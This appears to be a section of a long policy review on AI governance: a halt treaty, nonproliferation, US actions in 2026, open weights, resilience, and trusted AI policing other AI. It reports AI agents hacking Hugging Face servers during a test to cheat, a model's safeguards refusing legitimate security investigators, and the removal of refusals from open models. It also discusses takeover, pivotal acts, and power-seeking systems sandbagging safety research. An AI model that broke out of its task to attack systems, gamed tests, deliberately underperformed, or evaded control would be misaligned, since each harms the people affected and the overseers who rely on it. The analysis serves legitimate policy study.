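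These cases are good evidence that developers cannot reliably predict or correct their models. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since some come from artificial tests and none involves a system beyond human control. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

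They belong to MIRI's governance team, and their draft treaty shows what a halt would involve.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | only with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | free |
| Owning more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | only in monitored facilities |
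| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | prohibited |
| Using existing models; narrow AI such as self-driving cars | allowed |

The draft's limits are strict. It bans training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which California's duties begin. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with about 5 × 10^24. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

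A rough calculation shows why the draft pairs these two limits. An H100 can perform around 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore withhold chips from countries that stayed out, impose sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt their projects. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that strategies requiring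 everyone's cooperation were unworkable. The draft tries to answer that objection by having the two superpowers coerce countries that refuse, but it still fails if either superpower cheats successfully.

The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research, expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

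### Why the draft restricts research

Banning research is the most unusual part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They propose it mainly because better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years developers could do with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24, and the 16 unmonitored chips could match a prohibited training run in two weeks. After ten years, the number of operations needed would have fallen almost 60,000-fold.

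Progress can also come suddenly. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and monitoring data centres would then achieve little.

If AI research continued freely, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough for dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban is partly meant to avoid Bostrom's panopticon. It would restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance frontier AI, so that governments would not have to watch everyone who owns a computer.

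That estimate is already becoming outdated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. The draft lets people go on using existing models, but its drafters concede that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They wanted the halt to begin before that point. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need the more intrusive controls on use.

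### Where the two proposals conflict

The deepest disagreement is about whether anyone can be trusted with a powerful system. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can control individual AI systems reasonably well if they apply current methods thoroughly, but they fear fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors faster than people can check the work. They expect anyone who does this at full speed to lose control by default, but leave open the possibility of a slow version under international supervision. Scher and colleagues see no such safe path yet, and point out that regulators know no more than companies do about how to align advanced AI.

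Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Scher and colleagues about what governments will agree to. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Both plans need a way to verify what others are doing and ultimately rely on the threat of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues offer some support for Scher and colleagues' optimism, since they find that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. They advise the United States not to provoke it.

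Nonproliferation relies on society using the delay to build defences, and a third dispute is whether those defences will be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because they think at least one AI-enabled weapon is likely to be cheap to use and almost impossible to block.

A method for designing aligned AI would bring the two proposals much closer. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for stopping a careful laboratory, although Scher and colleagues would still want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. Their conditions for lifting the ban include a globally monitored AI project with strong controls on proliferation, so a successful halt would end in a strict form of nonproliferation.

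### What the United States did in 2026

The American government moved towards restriction on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to develop a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that it authorises no compulsory licence or approval.

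Ten days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

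Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations. In exchange, the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

OpenAI faced milder pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limit. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product will find it hard to refuse a request. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions*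 (2026) that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

For supporters of restriction, the Anthropic case is partly encouraging. A government stopped a frontier model within hours, which may be as fast as preventing a catastrophe requires. But this worked because both models were closed, and no order could have recalled published weights. The export controls also did not affect foreign models with similar abilities, so if Anthropic was right about what other systems could do, the nineteen days added little safety.

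The legal basis was also weak. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, a Biden-era rule would have added a category for model weights to the export-control list, but the Trump administration had cancelled it in 2025.

### Who controls the controllers?

Any system for deciding who may build powerful AI gives power to whoever runs it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this one of their main objections to nonproliferation. The policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that nonproliferation can last long.

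Hendrycks and colleagues answer that their plan leaves power with several states. They oppose both nationalising AI companies and an American project to monopolise superintelligence, which they expect China would sabotage. They also suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power, to use or rent out, so that people keep some economic leverage after AI takes over much of their work. This is a fair reply to the fear of a single world power. It does less for people in countries without advanced chips, because the states that control the chip supply would in practice decide which governments count as rogue.

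Scher and colleagues admit that a dictator could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, since a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. A halt would prevent anyone from gaining that kind of power while it lasted. They would also limit what the authorities could do, require openness and share control between countries. Their argument is persuasive when the alternative to a halt is an unregulated race to superintelligence, but less so when it is milder regulation, which would create neither a superintelligence nor a worldwide authority over research. The draft would also favour companies that already have powerful models, because they could keep using them while newcomers could not train equally powerful ones.

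Events in the United States show how quickly this problem can arise. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and was fighting the company in court when the June order came. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that outsiders could not tell whether the order was meant to protect safety or to crush a company the administration disliked. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

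Much of this danger comes from secrecy, which governments can avoid. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that officials may reasonably review dangerous models before release, and points to how they have long handled encryption. Export rules published the key lengths that required permission, while the assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and the deadline for finishing it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible vote to overrule the decision. Those checks suit a national licence better than a worldwide halt, because no court has authority over both the United States and China.

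## The case for wide access and a more resilient society

Some researchers reject both nonproliferation and a halt. One of their arguments is that wide access to AI protects people by stopping any one person, company or state from gaining overwhelming power. Another is that restrictions will not last, so governments should put their effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

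These arguments are easy to confuse, partly because the same people make both. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Howard later defended open models, while Narayanan now argues mainly for resilience. Someone who fears concentrated power has a reason to want the best models published quickly, while someone who relies on resilience may want developers to wait until hospitals and power companies have repaired their software.

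### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI's founders expected many AI systems to be safer than one. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk a project to build general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". In the emails reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman said this distributed future seemed the safest. When the two announced OpenAI that December, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether sharing the technology would empower Dr. Evil, the villain Russell later used. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor likewise. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, with nothing to counteract it.

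Scott Alexander criticised the plan the same month in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines idealists in 1920 who worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a design that anyone can build from Model T car parts, but a small mistake in building it blows up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they post the instructions to every household, and accidents are enough to destroy both hemispheres within a week.

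Alexander therefore worried less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. He pictured Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral works faster. The usual hope is that Dr. Good will make up the difference by attracting the best researchers. That advantage is lost if Dr. Good publishes the work before the testing is complete, because Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on. The most careless developer in the world then determines how soon it is used.

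Alexander agreed that openness would help prevent a monopoly if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, because many developers would then have systems of similar strength. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks, and about systems that pursue the wrong goals and resist correction. He also doubted that a monopoly was the worse danger. He argued that a government would normally break up a company that was becoming too powerful, unless the company's AI overtook the state before anyone noticed. But if AI can improve that fast, publishing the research is most dangerous. His reply does not consider that the government itself might get the monopoly.

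OpenAI's founders took the criticism seriously. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the essay, according to Internal Tech Emails. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, replied on 2 January 2016 that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wanted OpenAI to share less of its science as it came closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup", as OpenAI (2024) revealed while defending itself against his lawsuit.

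Eleven years later, several companies have models of similar strength, which fits Altman's picture better than it fits a hard takeoff. But this is weak evidence about what will happen once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. An aligned design method would reduce Dr. Amoral's advantage only if it took little extra time or money to use.

### Howard's case against licensing

In 2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier developers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that such rules would create the concentration of power they were supposed to prevent.

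He argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while the company's staff keep access to the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, anyone who wanted money or power would try to get the same access by training a model for about $100 million, bribing an employee or stealing the weights. The few who succeeded could become more powerful than any state. If AI never became that powerful, ordinary liability law would be enough without the licences.

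Howard would regulate how people use AI but not its development. Whoever did harm with a model would be liable for it. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need a safety check first. Governments would also protect the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller than policing every computer.

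Howard thinks that nobody can stop weights from spreading, but also that restrictions would leave power with a small group. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the small group will not keep its advantage for long if weights leak easily. He answers that weights would leak mainly to rich or ruthless people, which could plausibly be true for a while.

Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, since Fortune (2026) reported that it began with OpenAI's internal testing of an unreleased model. Howard could answer that testing is a kind of use, but a rule covering such tests would have to apply inside the laboratory before any release, and he opposes that kind of regulation. His advice not to hurry relied on a forecast of a less than 1% chance that AI would transform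 the world by 2043, which is much harder to defend now.

### Many AIs that check one another

Altman offered only an analogy for how many AIs would restrain a few bad ones. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a research organisation in California, developed a theory in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They describe civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. It consists of people, companies and machines that make requests of one another, and it has no single goal. People usually enter a voluntary exchange only if they expect to benefit, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that serve human wishes.

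Peterson and colleagues would add advanced AI systems to this network. Different owners would use them for different purposes, and no system would be strong enough to dominate the rest. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political theory advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Their plan also avoids the alignment problem of working out what all of humanity values before building the system.

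The plan depends on computers that AI systems cannot break into, because otherwise the strongest system could take over the others. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One example is capability-based security, in which each program gets only the permissions it needs. But companies have built a software industry worth trillions of dollars on less secure foundations and have little reason to start again. Peterson and colleagues propose growing secure systems inside the existing ones until they can replace them. They are not optimistic, and expect most organisations to respond to a major attack by spending even more on familiar methods that do not work.

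### The letter of July 2026

The debate over openness reached the US government when China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories, which it accused of stealing American research through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers.

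On 24 July dozens of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend even though most of their models are closed, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

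Most of the letter is about the economy. The companies argue that open models lower prices and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open models improve security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outside researchers can look for flaws. If everyone depended on a few closed models, one failure could affect them all. The companies admit that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software to people who run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

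Anthropic, which sells closed models and has the opposite interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

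Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The letter calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms". Both sides oppose a general ban, but they disagree about whether a government should act on a test result before anyone has been hurt. Amodei acknowledges that his proposal has a practical weakness, because the tests would have to be global and China would have to agree to them.

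The Hugging Face incident supports the letter's point about defenders. When the company's security staff tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, the model's safeguards blocked them because it could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Fortune (2026). They switched to Z.ai's open model GLM 5.2. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI.

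The case does not fully support this conclusion. A closed company could give verified security teams a version with fewer safeguards, which would have solved the immediate problem without publishing any weights. But this would not have addressed the second reason Hugging Face gave for using its own machines, which SC Media reports was to keep the attackers' data and stolen passwords from leaving the company.

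### Why restrictions may not last

Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan put less weight on openness as a good in itself. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They define an intervention as more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of expected harm and not harm that has already happened.
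- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention with all three features may still be right, but it needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. After Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. That order appears to have all three features. Officials feared future attacks, the order applied to a company that had attacked nobody, and the executive branch acted alone. California's SB 53 is also precautionary, but a legislature passed it and it mainly requires disclosure.

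Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation has a weaker basis for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The main techniques for building it are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match frontier abilities within months. To stop a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They fear that each new technology would lead governments to take more such powers, and cite the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s as a precedent.

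Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Export controls therefore only slow the spread of advanced chips, and the commentary raises the question of what governments will do with the extra time.

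### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether chips are a useful bottleneck depends on what a government is trying to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two targets. A frontier target is whatever the best AI can do at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a specific ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

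Training the best model costs more every year, so only a few developers with enormous computing clusters can do it, and a government can find them. But the cost of reproducing any particular level of ability keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and that two years later a company called Mosaic offered to match it for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

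Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their attack, not the best one, so a policy against misuse has to keep a fixed level of capability out of their hands, and it becomes more intrusive and less effective every year.

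Toner still thinks governments should act, and she criticises supporters of open source who propose no action. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During this time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

The buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough to finish the preparations. Suppose a model that can help novices make a pathogen appears in January 2027 and an equally capable one becomes widely available a year later. If it takes two years to build factories that can produce vaccines quickly, the factories will be a year late. They would be ready in time if researchers had predicted the capability a year before it appeared, or if developers delayed wide access by another year. Toner supports funding better forecasts, including trials of how much a model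 helps people with dangerous tasks, and making limited efforts to slow the spread of the most capable models.

Here the case for resilience conflicts with the case for openness. Toner values the present arrangement, in which the best models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. A company that published the weights of the world's best model as soon as it was ready would eliminate that buffer. Howard, however, wants everyone to have the full power of AI.

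Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is smaller than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but they also say that nonproliferation should give governments time to build defences. She observes that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The remaining disagreement is about how to divide effort between delaying proliferation and building defences.

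### What resilience involves

Bernardi and colleagues give the most systematic account of these defences. They divide the path from an AI system to a disaster into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Laws on developers and restrictions on access work at the first two steps, while adaptation works at the last three, on the assumption that AI will spread.

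A criminal may, for example, use AI to write convincing fake emails, trick an employee of an arms manufacturer into revealing a password, steal a weapon design and sell it to a hostile state. The company can make its staff's names and addresses hard to find, which is avoidance. It can train staff to recognise fake emails, which is a defence because it makes the trick less likely to succeed. It can also store false designs among the real ones, which is a remedy because it reduces the damage from the theft.

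The table sorts some larger measures in the same way. The measures for biological attacks come from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan, and the others come from Bernardi and colleagues.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack | Gradual loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | international agreements to prosecute attackers | screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials | limits on automated decisions where the stakes are high |
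| Defence | AI tools that find and repair software flaws | disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment | human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | backup power, plans for restarting the grid | rapid production of vaccines and treatments | authority to remove harmful AI decision-makers |

Many of these measures would be worthwhile without AI. Backup power can keep a hospital running through a storm or a cyberattack, and screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist who learned biology from books. The measures would also work against a model from any developer in any country, including one that no regulator can reach.

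To improve cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and to reward experts who report flaws in them. They are encouraged by earlier tools such as fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have long been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them more deeply.

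The comparison is imperfect, because a fuzzer finds a flaw but a skilled person still has to turn it into an attack. OpenAI's agents did both without human help. According to OpenAI, they combined stolen passwords with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Kapoor and Narayanan do expect a difficult transition. They think AI might give attackers a temporary advantage, as happened when computer worms first spread through the internet and teenagers were able to shut down leading shopping sites.

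Few governments have made the investment. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to how many people would have to cooperate. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water systems takes legislation, money and coordination between many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting companies is also more satisfying because it burdens those who create the risk. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. If AI models spread within months, a policy that takes decades will fail, however good its measures are.

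### When a developer loses control

Most of these arguments assume that a person is misusing AI. Toner says hers does not cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay also deals only with misuse.

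The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of resilience, because OpenAI had failed to control its own agents. METR found that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI made contact. The attacking agents reached some internal datasets and passwords, but *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported no evidence that they had altered the site's public models.

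A well-prepared company can therefore withstand at least some misaligned systems. But Hugging Face has AI experts and hardware that a rural hospital lacks, and the agents were trying to cheat in a test. They were not trying to survive, spread or take control of anything larger. A much more capable system with those aims would be harder to withstand.

A dangerous capability might also arrive without warning. An adaptation buffer exists only if the first developer to have the capability keeps it under control while everyone else prepares. If that developer loses control, society immediately faces the most capable system in the world, with no buffer. The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that the first serious AI accident will very likely happen inside a frontier laboratory during the testing of a new model, which would make open weights the mildest of the risks.

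Some defences, such as secure software and screening of DNA orders, would still hinder a runaway system, because it would need computers, money and probably people or machines to act for it. Bernardi and colleagues' measures against loss of control are less useful here, because they address institutions gradually handing decisions over to AI. Requiring human approval works only if the system submits its decisions, and removing a harmful AI decision-maker works only if somebody still has the power to do it.

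Other AI systems might contain a runaway AI, as Altman hoped, but only if they were similarly powerful. Peterson and colleagues agree that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one. They reply that anyone who can give a new AI the right goals can also design it not to take over, and should then spread the technology widely. This may be good advice for a careful developer, but it doesn't address the careless developer who has failed to give the AI the right goals.

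Toner also warns that adaptation could fail even against misuse alone if AI advances very fast. Society might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. Or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare.

Toner's distinction between targets suggests how to divide the work. Only frontier developers can lose control of the most capable system, and they need clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. She thinks export controls could realistically limit how many developers have such clusters, though they could never stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement. Her view is therefore compatible with laws that bind a few frontier developers, while society would rely on resilience to handle the risks from the many less advanced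 developers.

Resilience would protect better against loss of control if the leading developers adopted a method for designing aligned AI. If a careless developer a year behind the frontier then lost control of a system, defenders would already be using more powerful ones.

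## The case for using trusted AI systems to police the rest

Besides withstanding attacks, defenders with the most powerful AI systems could use them to find and stop unsafe AI projects. Not every developer would then have to adopt a safe design method. Altman and the Foresight researchers also hoped that AI systems would restrain one another, but they relied on a balance among many systems with nobody in charge. The proposals below assign the policing to particular systems that people have good reason to trust.

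The boldest plan is for one leading project to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. A more modest plan is to use AI to repair software, watch for runaway systems and help regulators. AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories, so a newer idea would have them refuse to work on illegal projects.

### One project that stops all the others

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower. Such a machine might leave people almost entirely alone, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security.

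A project could create a singleton by gaining a decisive lead in AI and then using that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom wants one mainly because it could solve problems that independent powers cannot solve between themselves, such as arms races. Enforcing a safe design method is such a problem, because no existing authority can reach every developer.

AI safety researchers later discussed a narrower idea, the "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site, defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. One example is using a limited AI to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. The stock example, from another wiki's *Pivotal act* entry, is to build tiny self-replicating machines and use them only to melt every GPU in the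 world.

The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer does not count, because dangerous AI projects would continue as before. In Arbital's version of Yudkowsky's card comparison, the aces are superintelligences. A joker that permanently kept aces from appearing would change the game, but a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not. By the formula for combined risk, keeping the number of developers at ten instead of a thousand would remove most of the danger if each developer's risk was small.

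### What the bold plan requires

The system that does the policing has to be aligned first, because a misaligned system powerful enough to stop every other AI project would itself be the catastrophe. Supporters hope to make alignment easier by building a limited AI that can perform one pivotal act and little else. Arbital concedes that this is hard, because safe, narrow systems such as Google Maps can't stop a superintelligence, and most tasks that would matter enough need general intelligence.

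The project also needs a large lead, because it must build and use its means of enforcement before a rival finishes. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead even if AI improved gradually, but later noted that the argument contained a big mistake. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar dispute about countries. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and so neutralise its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. The models on sale in late 2026 don't suggest that any company has a decisive lead, though outsiders cannot compare the unreleased ones.

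Finally, the project needs either permission to act or enough power to act without it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that does what its owners want is still subject to the laws that apply to them. A company may not break into a competitor's data centre, so the good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. If it did so anyway, the public backlash might become so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to continue. A government has more legal power than a company, but only within its own borders.

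### Using AI to repair, monitor and inspect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the modest plan in *AI for AI safety* in March 2025. He proposes directing the work of advanced AI systems towards three goals: making AI safe, measuring its risks, and restraining its development when necessary. The improvement could come from many small actions by different people and systems, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", so no single action has to save the world.

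Some of this work would make it harder for a rogue AI to succeed. AI systems could prove that large amounts of software are secure, leaving fewer computers to break into. They could also watch for signs of rogue activity, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up the development of vaccines. Ordinary AI systems competing in the economy would leave a rogue AI fewer easy ways to make money.

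AI could also help design ways for governments to enforce rules, such as mechanisms for monitoring chips, inspections that protect trade secrets, and agreements whose terms each side can verify. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that uses aligned systems to help governments and international bodies detect and defend against unaligned AI from less cautious developers. Public authorities could then decide when to act, and Magma would not need to seize power itself.

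Carlsmith's list also includes cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, as an extreme case, military enforcement, which he considers one of the scariest uses of AI for safety. Even purely defensive work can conflict with other proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal relies on rival countries being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, and better cybersecurity would make the milder forms of sabotage harder.

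AI systems that help build better AI systems could start a feedback loop in which capabilities improve faster and faster. Carlsmith wants a second loop, in which safe systems help researchers make the next, more capable systems safe. If only the first loop starts, people will soon have systems they cannot control. He suggests that one good time to slow development might be a "sweet spot", when AI is good enough to transform safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, because safe systems could then make full use of the delay. He does not think the case for waiting until then is conclusive, since slowing down earlier might be useful practice for slowing down later.

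He is not sure that this sweet spot exists or would last long enough to be useful. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. A power-seeking system may deliberately do such research badly, and a system clever enough to help may already be able to take over. AI may also learn to speed up capabilities research well before it can do much for safety, or companies may spend too little on the safety work.

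Even if the trusted systems really are aligned, they could fail to protect people from a careless developer's AI. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would be enough, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust good systems with the power and resources they need. His objection is most serious for AI at least as capable as the best humans. Against a weaker system, software repairs and monitoring could prevent a lot of harm even if they failed occasionally.

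### AI programmers that refuse

Rules for programmers have so far had to influence humans, and the experiment on the ACM's code of ethics gave little reason to hope that they do. AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories, so the conduct that matters is increasingly theirs. A company can train a model to refuse certain work, and every copy will then tend to refuse it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such refusals might work. It covers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. An "AI henchman" is equally loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would not be worthwhile. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on the agent without giving it the rights of a person. *The Law-Following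 AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

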